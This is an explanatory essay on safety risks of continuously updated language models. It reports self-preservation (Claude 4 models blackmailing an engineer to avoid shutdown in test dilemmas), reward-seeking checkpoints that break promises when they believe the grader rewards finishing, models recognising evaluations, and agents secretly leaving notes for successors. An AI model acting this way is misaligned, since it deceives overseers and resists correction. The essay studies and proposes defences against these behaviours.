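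| Promises broken | Belief: grader rewards finishing | Belief: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Later checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The later checkpoint had broken the promise about 87 percent of the time before it saw any documents, so the notable change is the fall to 9 percent. The checkpoint could behave honestly, but whether it did depended heavily on what it believed would earn reward.

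The researchers also gave graders and other authorities opposite preferences about harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. To combine features that were common or rare to begin with, they compared log-odds:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

Here p₁ is how often the model uses a feature when it believes that the grader wants it and the other authority does not, and p₂ is how often it does so when the beliefs are reversed. For the table above, the formula gives about 0.7 for the earlier checkpoint and 4.2 for the later one. Across 14 coding tests, the average preference for the grader over users and leadership rose during training. Preferences in conflicts without the grader changed comparatively little, which suggests that the models had become more sensitive to graders in particular.

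This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more reward-seeking. But it comes from one training run, the trend varied between tests, and the checkpoints were not the publicly released o3, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning would erase earlier safety training. Other models show signs of related behaviour. In about 5 percent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of being graded, even where neither the prompt nor the model's own text mentioned grading.

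Reward-seeking would also make later safety training less informative. If a developer trains a model to stop behaving badly, the model may learn only that this grader penalises the behaviour, and its score improves whether or not it has learned anything more.

### When a new belief changes an old goal

Seth Herd argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that a model might begin to act on its goals differently even if the goals stay the same. For example, training might make an agent helpful, harmless and honest towards people. If the agent later concludes that some animals or AI systems count as people, and remembers that conclusion, it will apply the same goal to them too. Herd compares this to a child who learns where meat comes from and becomes a vegetarian.

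The argument depends on four claims: agents will keep what they learn, some of what they learn will change how their goals apply, developers can't easily separate those lessons from useful ones, and the changes will add up to something important.

The claim that agents will keep what they learn looks right. In April 2025, Herd knew of no agent that directed its own long-term learning, but there was an obvious commercial reason to build one. ChatGPT now writes and revises its own notes. Herd's argument applies even if agents learn only through written notes, so keeping the weights frozen would not remove the risk.

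Experiments also support the claim that beliefs can change how a model applies a goal. Højmark and colleagues trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then trained it on documents about a fictional EU law that required a certain coding style. In its written reasoning, the model concluded that the leadership must want to comply with the law, so it adopted the style while keeping the same goal. Similarly, in *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical safety fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended character they had been trained on first.

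But a stored belief does not always affect behaviour. In Højmark and colleagues' early experiments, models could state the new belief when asked but often failed to use it in coding tasks. The researchers had to change their training method to make the belief more prominent. They also used millions of tokens of consistent text, whereas an agent might record a conclusion once and never come back to it.

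There is less evidence on whether developers could filter out the risky lessons. Bach and colleagues' results are somewhat discouraging, because the examples that weakened refusals looked completely ordinary. A belief spread across millions of weights is also much harder to inspect than a written note, which a person or another model can read before an agent relies on it.

The claim that such changes will add up is the least certain. Herd's examples are anecdotes, such as reports of chatbots that claimed to be self-aware, or that talked to one another at length and began to plot a revolution. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes a more specific mechanism. Most values give an agent no reason to pass them on, but an agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to write notes that make later copies want long-term influence too.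 Such a value could spread even if it was rare at first. In the paper's example, an agent that dislikes how its developer treats AI systems secretly leaves notes about this for its successors, and the concern eventually becomes a motive for taking power.

The same essay concedes that nobody had seen a clear case of this, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback is a poor channel for such messages because people decide which behaviour to strengthen. Herd allows that an agent that reflected on its values might become more consistent in a good way. The argument gives a sound reason to expect that learning can change what a trained goal means in practice, but it does not show how often this will happen or that the result will usually be worse.

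### Good behaviour that carries over

If narrow training in bad behaviour can affect a model's behaviour more widely, perhaps narrow training in good behaviour can too. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using older Claude models that had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI reads a company's emails and finds that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes used the affair to blackmail the engineer.

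The most obvious remedy was to train on examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas. About 10,000 such examples lowered the rate of bad behaviour in three kinds of dilemma from 22 percent to only 15 percent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

In a very different dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Three million tokens of this data worked as well as about 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test, and the model trained on it also did better in a broader audit. The result depended on the quality of the answers. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent.

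Documents about those principles, combined with stories about AIs that behave well, also reduced blackmail, from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. This is the opposite of emergent misalignment, because examples from one kind of situation improved behaviour in another. It also fits Herd's claim that beliefs affect how a model acts, but here the new beliefs made it act better.

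The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, which is a good sign for a model that keeps learning. But Kutasov and colleagues chose training environments that rewarded harmless behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that the improvement would survive months of training on accepted code edits or user ratings. They also say they would not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat where training encourages cheating.

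Further training can repair faults as well as cause them. A frozen model keeps every fault until its developer releases a new version, but a system that updates every few hours could correct one the same day. In 2025, OpenAI researchers found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour in a model with emergent misalignment.

Safety training can also hide a fault without removing it. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those used to test it, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods.

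## Testing a model that keeps changing

When a developer tests whether a model still refuses dangerous requests, the result applies to the weights that were tested. Continuous updating changes those weights, so the result no longer holds unless something limits how far the model's behaviour can move before the next test. This argument depends on how much a test reveals about a model even when its weights are fixed, and on whether anything can provide such a limit.

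### A coding assistant after six months

In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrated the problem with a hypothetical coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. After release, its weights change whenever programmers accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

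Six months later, all three findings may be out of date. Legitimate conversations with security researchers have made CodeBot better at exploiting vulnerabilities. Other users have objected to its refusals, often truthfully ("I'm a security professional"). Because CodeBot learns from what satisfies people, it now gives way more easily when someone objects. It may also have learned to recognise the formal, systematic questions evaluators ask, and to be more careful with them than with ordinary requests.

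All three changes could happen without an attacker. The loss of refusals has the best support, since fine-tuning on harmless data has weakened refusals in several experiments. A model could plausibly also get better at exploiting vulnerabilities, but probably more slowly, because adding an ability is generally much harder than removing one. It would learn to recognise tests only if something rewarded it for telling them apart from ordinary use, which repeated testing could do.

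### What freezing still provides

Tests don't cover everything a frozen model might do either. Evaluators try some thousands of prompts, and users type millions of others. The same weights can behave differently when an operator adds new tools, documents or saved notes to the context. Frozen models may also recognise tests, as Cursor's Composer 2 sometimes recognised a fake environment. A test result shows how certain weights behaved in certain situations, so it isn't a guarantee even when the weights are frozen.

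This weakens the contrast with a changing model, but freezing still has practical advantages. If a tester finds a fault, someone else can check it by running the same prompts through the same weights. If a new version turns out badly, the developer can go back to the old one. Researchers in different places can study the same model for months and combine their findings. A better test invented later can show how a frozen model has behaved all along. With a changing model, some of the evidence goes out of date while researchers are still collecting it.

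### One bad update in 100,000

Suppose that each update has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an unacceptable change, and that 10,000 updates take place between tests. If the updates are independent, the chance of at least one such change is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{10{,}000} \approx 9.5\%$$

On Cursor's five-hour cycle, 10,000 updates would take almost six years. A model that updated every minute would get through them in a week.

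Each update starts from the weights that the last one left, so the updates are not really independent. Even so, the chance of at least one bad update can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, which is 10 percent. If bad updates always came in runs of ten, for example because one corrupted batch of data spoiled them all, the chance of at least one would fall to about 1 percent, but each failure would be larger.

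A more serious problem is that the chance of a bad change may not stay at 1 in 100,000 per update. Research on safety basins suggests that refusals can persist through some change in the weights and then collapse. If the chance per update rose steadily from 1 in 100,000 at the first update to 1 in 10,000 at the last, the chance of at least one bad change would be about 42 percent.

Updates can also do harm together even if each is acceptable alone. After 10,000 equal steps in random directions, the weights end up about 100 steps from where they started, compared with 10,000 if every step goes in the same direction. User feedback will push the weights in a consistent direction whenever people consistently reward the same thing, such as agreement.

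The failure rate of 1 in 100,000 is only an illustration, and the real rate would be very hard to establish. To be 95 percent confident that it was no higher than 1 in 100,000, a developer would need to see about 300,000 updates in a row without a failure. At one update every five hours, that would take about 170 years.

### Limits on distance

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a drift bound, which would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested. A model that moved beyond that distance would have to be evaluated again. Measuring distance in weights takes little compute, and a limit on it would detect a runaway update or a long drift in one direction.

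But a small distance in weights need not mean a small change in behaviour. Suppose a very simple model refuses a request whenever

$$s = 100\,w_1 + w_2$$

is positive, and that w₁ is 0.02 and w₂ is −1, so s is 1. Lowering w₁ by 0.02 makes s equal −1, and the model stops refusing. Raising w₂ by 5 makes s equal 6, and the model refuses as before. The harmless change is 250 times as large as the harmful one. Large networks are likewise far more sensitive to some directions than to others, which is how a rank-1 adapter could make a model broadly misaligned. The reverse also happens. If a programmer swaps two neurons in a layer along with all their connections, the weights may move a long way, but the network computes exactly the same function.

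In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues looked for ways to tell when a modified model has become a different one. They knew of no technique that could use the amount of fine-tuning to bound the change in a model's behaviour, and doubted that one would appear soon. The size of an update might still serve as a rough indicator, but researchers would first have to test how well it predicts changes in behaviour for each training method.

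They prefer to measure behaviour directly. One way is to give each version a score in several broad areas of ability and add up the differences:

$$d = \sum_i \lvert C_{o,i} - C_{a,i} \rvert$$

Here C with subscripts o and i is the original model's score in area i, and C with subscripts a and i is the altered model's score. Adding the differences has an advantage over taking only the largest one, because small losses accumulate in the sum, whether they occur successively in one area or across different areas.

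Another way is to compare the two versions' answers question by question. A measure called CAPA corrects their agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

c_obs is how often the versions agree, and c_exp is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would. Suppose both versions answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly. Unrelated models would agree on about 65 percent, counting the times when both happened to pick the same wrong answer. If the two versions agree on 90 percent, κ is about 0.71. Their accuracy is identical, yet they answer one question in ten differently, a change that an average score would hide.

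For safety, the choice of what to measure matters more than the formula. CodeBot could stop refusing requests it used to refuse while staying just as capable, so a limit based on ability scores would miss the change. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's inclinations can change while its capabilities stay the same, and leave a measure of both to future work.

### A test before every update

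Cursor tests each new version of Composer and releases it only if it has not become significantly worse. This check can catch a sudden loss of any ability it tests, but it can miss gradual losses.

Suppose a model gives unsafe responses to 2 percent of 1,000 harmful prompts, with a standard error of about 0.4 points. If each update adds 0.1 points to that rate, comparing each version with the previous one will almost never reveal the increase. After 50 updates, or about ten days on Cursor's cycle, the rate will be 7 percent. Comparing each version with the one evaluators originally approved would probably reveal the trend after about 20 updates, so a gate should always include that comparison.

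Stricter gates also block more good updates. Suppose a gate has 20 independent tests and rejects any update that scores at least two standard errors worse on any of them. Chance alone would block 37 percent of harmless updates. A developer can avoid this by using more prompts, which costs money, or by tolerating larger losses, which lets more faults through.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adds that a model under constant evaluation may learn to pass evaluations instead of learning to be safe. Keeping the test prompts out of the training data helps, but discarding every update that fails still selects for versions that pass. This selection is weak if few updates fail, but much stronger if a developer keeps adjusting the training until the model passes, so some tests should be withheld from the developer.

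If each update must pass a test before release, the weights have to stay fixed during the test. Cursor can do this because it trains between releases. If a model made persistent updates in the middle of a conversation, there would be no time to test each one before it took effect.

### Logs and rollback

A log of updates helps investigators find a bad one after it has been made. If a developer has saved 10,000 versions and the latest is faulty, testing the middle version shows which half contains the first faulty one. Repeating this on the remaining half each time finds it in about 14 tests, if the fault persisted once it appeared. Saving that many versions takes relatively little storage if they are small adapters, but far more if they are full copies of a large model.

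When an update made GPT-4o flatter users in 2025, people noticed within days, and OpenAI solved the problem by going back to an earlier version. But a hidden trigger, or slightly worse security in generated code, could go unnoticed for months. Rolling back would then also discard months of useful learning, and it would not repair code that customers had already installed.

Even a complete log may not show what caused a failure. The harm could come from the original training, from something the model learned later, or from both, which makes it harder to decide who is responsible. A detailed log also has to record what users taught the model, so the provider has another store of private data to protect.

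### Fixed parts and internal checks

Another proposal is to separate the parts of a model that implement safety from those that learn. Freezing some of the weights is not enough, because a layer's output depends on both the frozen and the changing weights. That is why an adapter can undo refusals without changing the original model's weights.

A separate filter that reads the model's inputs and outputs is a better candidate for the fixed part. Evaluators can test it once, and nothing the model learns will alter it. It would catch recognisable dangerous content, such as working malware, but would probably miss flattery or subtly insecure code. The model might also start writing in ways that the filter's developers never tested.

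Developers could also monitor the mechanisms inside the model that produce a behaviour. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares ordinary evaluation to a driving test for a car that rebuilds its engine afterwards, and this monitoring to checking that the brakes are still connected. If researchers knew which 50 internal features implement refusal, software could check them after every batch of updates. That might take far less computing than trying thousands of prompts. It might also show that the features were degrading before the model stopped refusing, which would be especially useful if refusals tend to collapse suddenly.

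The tools for this are immature. Researchers have mostly developed them on fixed networks, and a feature that indicates refusal in the tested model may mean something else after a million updates. Peng and colleagues partly tested the idea by jointly limiting weights and refusal features. This reduced unsafe responses but did not eliminate them, so a list of known features may not capture everything that matters. Monitoring refusal would also miss CodeBot's growing skill at exploiting vulnerabilities.

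### Allowing only temporary updates

The simplest limit is to discard every weight change when a session ends, as most test-time training does. Each session then starts from the weights that evaluators tested, so faults can't build up from one session to the next. If each session has a 1 in 100,000 chance of going wrong, there is still a 9.5 percent chance that at least one of 10,000 sessions will, but the fault disappears when that session ends. Assuming a constant risk is also much more reasonable here, because no session inherits another's changes.

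Evaluators would still need to test long sessions, including ones where a user tries to teach the model something harmful. A bad lesson could also outlast a session if the model wrote it in a saved note. The main drawback is that the weights retain nothing, so this option loses the benefit persistent updates are meant to provide. It comes closest of all these safeguards to keeping an evaluation valid. The others make failures less likely or easier to repair, and a system with persistent updates would need several of them together.

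### European rules for systems that learn

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, already provides for systems that keep learning. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as medical devices. Providers must put these systems through a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements that they can often carry out themselves. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment.

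Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. The amendments that the Council of the EU (2026) published in July keep this exception.

The law also addresses feedback loops, in which a learning system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. The European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out a duty to eliminate or reduce the risk of such loops as far as possible. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes them as one cause of a shift in the data a model receives. For example, a system that favours male applicants could lead a company to hire more men, and then learn from those hires that men are the better candidates.

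This duty does not apply yet. According to the law firm Orrick's summary of the amendments, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the high-risk requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. For most systems already on the market by then, the rules will apply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. It is unclear whether months of learned changes would count as a change in design.

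The exception for learning is easiest to use for a narrow system, such as one that adjusts an alarm threshold between fixed limits. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report with support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, interprets the law as requiring learned changes to stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that nobody can generally predict how a deep learning model will change before seeing the new data. A provider could instead specify the update procedure and the tests that every update must pass, but it is unclear whether regulators would accept that. In June 2026, the Commission was still writing its guidelines on substantial modification.

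Approving each system separately can also miss risks that arise between systems. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm about a patient after the operation. The first system's provider recalibrates it under an approved plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. A given risk score now means something different from what it meant when the alarm system was tested, so the alarm system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

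General-purpose assistants fit these rules poorly. A regulator can check whether a recruitment tool has moved away from its stated purpose and assessed starting point, but a chatbot used for many different tasks usually has neither.

### Medical devices, aircraft and the 30-day window

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed procedure for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and assess their impact. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each, but other changes can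 still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

The plans can cover updates that software makes automatically, as the National Law Review noted of the December 2024 version. That version also dealt with gradual drift. Makers bring many devices to the US market by showing that they are equivalent to an existing device. RAPS (2024), an association of regulatory professionals, reported that the comparison must use the existing device as it was before any changes under its plan. Those changes can become part of the baseline only after the FDA has cleared them in a later submission. This is the same precaution as comparing every version of a model with the one that evaluators originally approved.

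Change control plans suit devices that do a narrow task and whose answers can later be checked. A program that detects tumours in scans can learn from biopsy results, and its maker can specify how many tumours each new version must find. Nobody could list the planned changes and pass marks for everything a general assistant does.

Aviation authorities approve a defined configuration of an aircraft, so a component that changed in flight would no longer match what they had approved. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says the proposed third issue of its AI guidance adds reinforcement learning to the techniques covered. Covering the technique does not mean permitting a system to learn in service, since a manufacturer can train a controller by reinforcement learning and freeze it before approval.

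For the most capable general models, US policy also relies on testing before release. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On Cursor's five-hour cycle, a developer would produce 144 versions in 30 days. If government testers spent the whole period on one version, their findings would apply to a version that users had stopped receiving weeks earlier. To test such a system usefully, the government would need access to the update procedure and its gates, and continued access after release to sample later versions.

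## Why people are trusted although their brains change

Aviation authorities approve an aircraft in a fixed configuration, but they also license pilots, whose synapses change during every flight. People have good reason to trust pilots and surgeons even though human brains never stop changing. This suggests that constant change doesn't by itself make a system untrustworthy.

The argument shows that a system doesn't have to be fixed to deserve trust, but not that a continuously updated model would deserve it, because a model's weights might change in very different ways from a brain's synapses. Trust in people also has limits. The US Air Force requires at least two officers to act together to launch a nuclear missile, however reliable each of them has been.

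### How much adults change

Psychologists usually measure stability by testing the same people twice and correlating the scores. A correlation near 1 means people kept almost the same positions relative to one another, and a correlation of 0 means the first scores don't help predict the second. Personality traits describe how people usually behave, such as how anxious or organised they are. Values are the goals people consider important, such as security or caring for others.

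*A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) tested over 2,400 Australian adults in 2017 and again in 2019. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years. *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) combined 152 earlier studies to compare people of different ages over the same interval. *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) covered the longest interval of the four, using tests that 1,795 Americans took in adolescence and 50 years later.

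| Measure | Interval | Average correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traits, Australian adults | 2 years | 0.75 | Lake and colleagues |
| Values, Australian adults | 2 years | 0.55 | Lake and colleagues |
| Traits, from college age | 6.7 years | 0.54 | Roberts and DelVecchio |
| Traits, from age 30 | 6.7 years | 0.64 | Roberts and DelVecchio |
| Traits, from ages 50 to 70 | 6.7 years | 0.74 | Roberts and DelVecchio |
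| Values, Dutch people aged 16 to 84 | 12 years | 0.44 | Leijen and colleagues |
| Traits, from adolescence | 50 years | 0.23 (0.31 after correcting for measurement error) | Damian and colleagues |

If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.75 means that someone in the top half for a trait has a 77 percent chance of still being there two years later. At 0.31, the chance is 60 percent, not much better than a coin flip. (An even longer study, Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016), in *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, found almost no stability, but teachers gave the first ratings and the participants or their friends and relatives gave the later ones, which probably lowered the correlations.)

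Some of the apparent change is noise in the tests. The Dutch participants' values correlated at 0.53 after one year. If the drop from 1 to 0.53 had all been real change and had continued at the same pace, the correlation would have been practically zero after 12 years, but it was 0.44. Dividing 0.44 by 0.53 gives 0.83, a rough estimate of how stable the underlying values were over the other 11 years.

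Averages can hide people whose values changed a lot, and those people matter most for trust. Leijen and colleagues also compared how each person ranked nine values in 2008 and 2020. The average correlation was 0.61, but for a quarter of people it was below 0.47, and for a few the ranking almost reversed. Some of those few may have answered carelessly. The youngest generation changed most. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) found that Germans' values kept developing in adulthood, though more slowly than before it.

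Responsibility and compassion, the traits that seem most relevant to trust, had the lowest correlations (0.71 and 0.66) of the 15 traits that Lake and colleagues measured, while sociability had the highest (0.83). Values were generally more stable in people who considered them very important, but caring for others and being dependable were exceptions. The team suggests that social norms press people to act on these two values however important they consider them. If so, the kindness that people rely on in one another comes partly from character and partly from continuing social pressure. The figures may be a little too high, because only 39 percent of those who took the first values survey also took the last, and those who stayed were more agreeable and conscientious.

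Most long-term personality change is in a direction that other people welcome. Damian and colleagues found an average shift of half a standard deviation towards greater maturity over 50 years. Patients trust doctors whose personalities have changed a good deal since they chose the job. The study *Do students’ personality traits change during medical training?* found a correlation of 0.56 between students' trait scores six years apart, about the same as in other young adults. The students became considerably more agreeable (by 0.72 standard deviations) and slightly less conscientious (by 0.25).

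### Brakes on plasticity

Experience shapes some brain circuits much more easily during critical periods early in life. As a critical period closes, a dense mesh of sugars and proteins, called the perineuronal net, forms around certain neurons and their synapses. Carulli and Verhaagen (2021), in *An Extracellular Perspective on CNS Maturation*, describe these nets as a brake on plasticity, because disrupting them in adult animals makes the circuits as changeable as they were in youth. According to *Molecular and Cellular Mechanisms of Synaptogenesis and Synaptic Refinement*, experience keeps changing circuits after a critical period, but within narrower limits.

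This could partly explain why adults change less than children, but there is no good evidence that such a brake keeps a person's values fixed. A developer could imitate it by lowering a model's learning rate as the model gets older, but that would also slow the learning that the updates were for.

### Innate drives

Another possible reason is that learning barely changes the parts of the brain that make people want things. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) divide the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and hippocampus, and a steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. Atlases of the mouse brain show that the steering regions have far more types of neuron, although the learning regions have more neurons overall. They attribute this to the learning regions repeating one general-purpose design, while the steering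 regions contain hundreds of specialised circuits for drives such as thirst and loneliness. These drives can change, as they do at puberty, but the change is more like a program updating a few variables than like gradient descent.

Chen and Macosko took the idea of the two subsystems from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, so their review is not independent support for his theory. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes argues that all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from innate reward circuits. A learning algorithm doesn't develop such desires by itself. If programmers set the reward of the game-playing system MuZero to zero, it would make random moves forever.

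Byrnes's *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025) proposes a drive he calls Approval Reward, which makes people feel good when someone paying attention to them seems pleased, and bad when that person seems displeased. The same signal also responds to imagined approval, so people take pride in following a rule when nobody is watching. For example, someone saving for a car can feel proud today, even though they won't get the car for three months.

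Approval Reward allows a person's goals to change, since people are usually comfortable changing them if those they admire would approve. Byrnes expects an agent without this drive to resist such changes, because an agent that wants to cure cancer is less likely to cure it if it stops wanting to. If he is right, people are trustworthy partly because they keep caring what others think of them, which gives others a way to correct them.

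A commenter on *A case for AI alignment being difficult* doubts that values are innate in a species that produced both the Jains, who try not to harm any living thing, and Genghis Khan's Mongols. Byrnes can reply that the same drive leads to different values among people who admire different things, but if so, the drive does little to guarantee good values. Many evolutionary psychologists also reject Byrnes's view that the cortex starts without innate knowledge. The steering regions also learn to some extent. *Sequential Activation of Lateral Hypothalamic Neuronal Populations during Feeding* cites evidence that neurons in the hypothalamus change their responses when an animal learns to associate a signal with food, and that an area involved in aggression responds more strongly after repeated fights. Approval Reward itself is a hypothesis, and Byrnes acknowledges that its details are unknown.

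The theory gives reasons both to trust and to distrust AI systems. Language models learn from human writing, so they often act as though they cared about approval, but Byrnes doesn't claim to know whether this will last as they become more capable. Reinforcement learning is more worrying, because Byrnes predicts that rewarding a robot whenever someone notices it following rules would teach it to want to be noticed following rules. The later o3 checkpoint that Højmark and colleagues tested behaved somewhat like that, since whether it kept a promise depended mostly on what it believed the grader would reward.

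People also trust one another because they can often guess what someone with similar drives would do in a new situation. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that AI motives less like ours would be harder to predict, but cites current models' good behavior in unfamiliar cases as some reassurance.

### Licences, supervision and liability

People whose jobs could do serious harm are checked throughout their careers, because they can change. US airline captains aged 40 or over need a new medical certificate every six months, and they regularly practise emergencies in a simulator while an examiner watches. British doctors have an appraisal every year. Every five years, the General Medical Council decides whether they can keep their licence, partly on the basis of feedback from colleagues and patients.

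These checks mostly cover health, knowledge and skill. Nobody has a reliable test of whether a pilot still wants to land safely, so airlines also depend on the other pilot in the cockpit. Hospitals similarly depend on nurses and colleagues who see a doctor work every day. Courts and regulators can punish misconduct by taking away a person's money, licence or freedom.

A provider could recheck a model far more often than every six months. It could also have one model supervise another, though a copy of the same model would probably share its faults. Liability is harder to apply to a model, because it has no savings or career to lose and a prison sentence would mean nothing to it. A court can make the provider pay instead, which gives the provider a reason to test the model but doesn't motivate the model to behave well.

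### When trust in people fails

In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew an airliner into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. He had a valid medical certificate. A doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks earlier, but neither the airline nor the aviation authorities knew. Periodic medical examinations failed to catch his condition because it changed between them and he hid it.

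Supervisors can also see a change and fail to act. Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. Colleagues had noticed his increasingly extreme views during his training, yet he received good evaluations and a promotion. He had also been writing to a radical preacher. Byrnes's theory may explain radicalisation. Someone who starts to seek the approval of extremists could adopt very different goals without any change in the underlying drive. A model that learned from its users' approval could change in a similar way if its users changed.

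Brain injuries show how much trustworthy behaviour depends on intact brain tissue. Phineas Gage was a respected railway foreman in Vermont until 1848, when an explosion drove an iron bar through the front of his brain. He survived, but his doctor described him as impulsive and unreliable, and his employers wouldn't give him his old job back. He later spent years driving stagecoaches in Chile, so he seems to have recovered much of his self-control.

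In 2003, two neurologists described a schoolteacher who had made sexual advances to a child while he had a tumour in the orbitofrontal region. He still knew that this was wrong. The urges stopped after surgeons removed the tumour, which is about as close as medicine comes to restoring an earlier version of a person. They returned when the tumour grew back.

### One model in place of many people

If one doctor in 10,000 became dangerous each year, a country with 300,000 doctors would have 30 new cases a year, and the other doctors could notice and replace them. If copies of a single model did all the work instead, and the model had the same yearly chance of becoming dangerous, the long-run average would still be 30 cases a year. But nearly every year would have no cases, and one year in 10,000 would have 300,000 at once, with no unaffected colleague to raise the alarm. Psychologists' correlations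 wouldn't show such a change, because they compare individuals with one another and every copy would have changed by the same amount.

A shared model can also accumulate experience much faster than a person. If a million users each read and write 10,000 tokens a day, the model can learn from 10 billion tokens daily. If an employee's first six months of work amount to 12 million tokens, a check after each equivalent amount of experience would be needed about every two minutes. The amount of text is a poor measure of how much a model changes, but a schedule designed for pilots would clearly be too slow.

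People also have very little experience with language models whose weights are updated frequently. Cursor described its five-hour update cycle for Composer only in March 2026. Insurers, by contrast, can use decades of claims to estimate how often surgeons make serious mistakes, and everyone has a lifetime's experience of other people.

A model is much easier to restore and test than a person. A provider can save a copy before every update and go back to it if the update goes wrong. The provider can also test a thousand copies in different emergencies in an afternoon and then discard them, so the model in service retains nothing from the tests. A pilot, by contrast, remembers the last simulator session and always knows that the examiner is there.

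Developers can also read every weight in a model, although they can't yet interpret most of them. Byrnes doubts that inspection would be enough for a system that keeps learning. Developers would have to pause it repeatedly to re-examine its changing beliefs and desires, and a less careful competitor that never paused would get ahead.

### Learning quickly without changing motives

In people, skills and knowledge can change much faster than motives. Someone can learn a new job in months, while the Dutch study suggests that most people's values change only moderately over a decade. A system that worked the same way could learn as fast as a person while its motives stayed close to those it had when it was tested.

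One could attempt this by fixing the source of reward and letting everything else learn. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes separates drives that intelligence may need, such as curiosity, from other human drives, such as kindness to friends, that a programmer could include or leave out. But a fixed reward doesn't guarantee good motives. Chen and Macosko give the example of caribou, which migrate according to the length of the day. The plants they eat now grow earlier because the climate is warmer, so the same drive brings the caribou to their food too late. People's taste for sugar causes similar trouble now that sugar is abundant.

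Language models have no known equivalent of the steering subsystem. The same weights affect what a model knows and how it treats people, which is why training on insecure code could make GPT-4o hostile in unrelated conversations. Keeping the weights fixed and storing new facts as text better separates what a model learns from how it treats people, although a new belief can still change how it applies an existing goal.

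Some evidence suggests that weight updates could be selective too. Sparse memory finetuning added facts with little forgetting, and Claude's improved behaviour survived later reinforcement learning. But neither experiment tested whether good behaviour would last through long training on ordinary work. A more direct experiment would update a model thousands of times on such work and measure, after each stage, how much it had learned and how much its behaviour had changed in situations where being honest or obedient had drawbacks.
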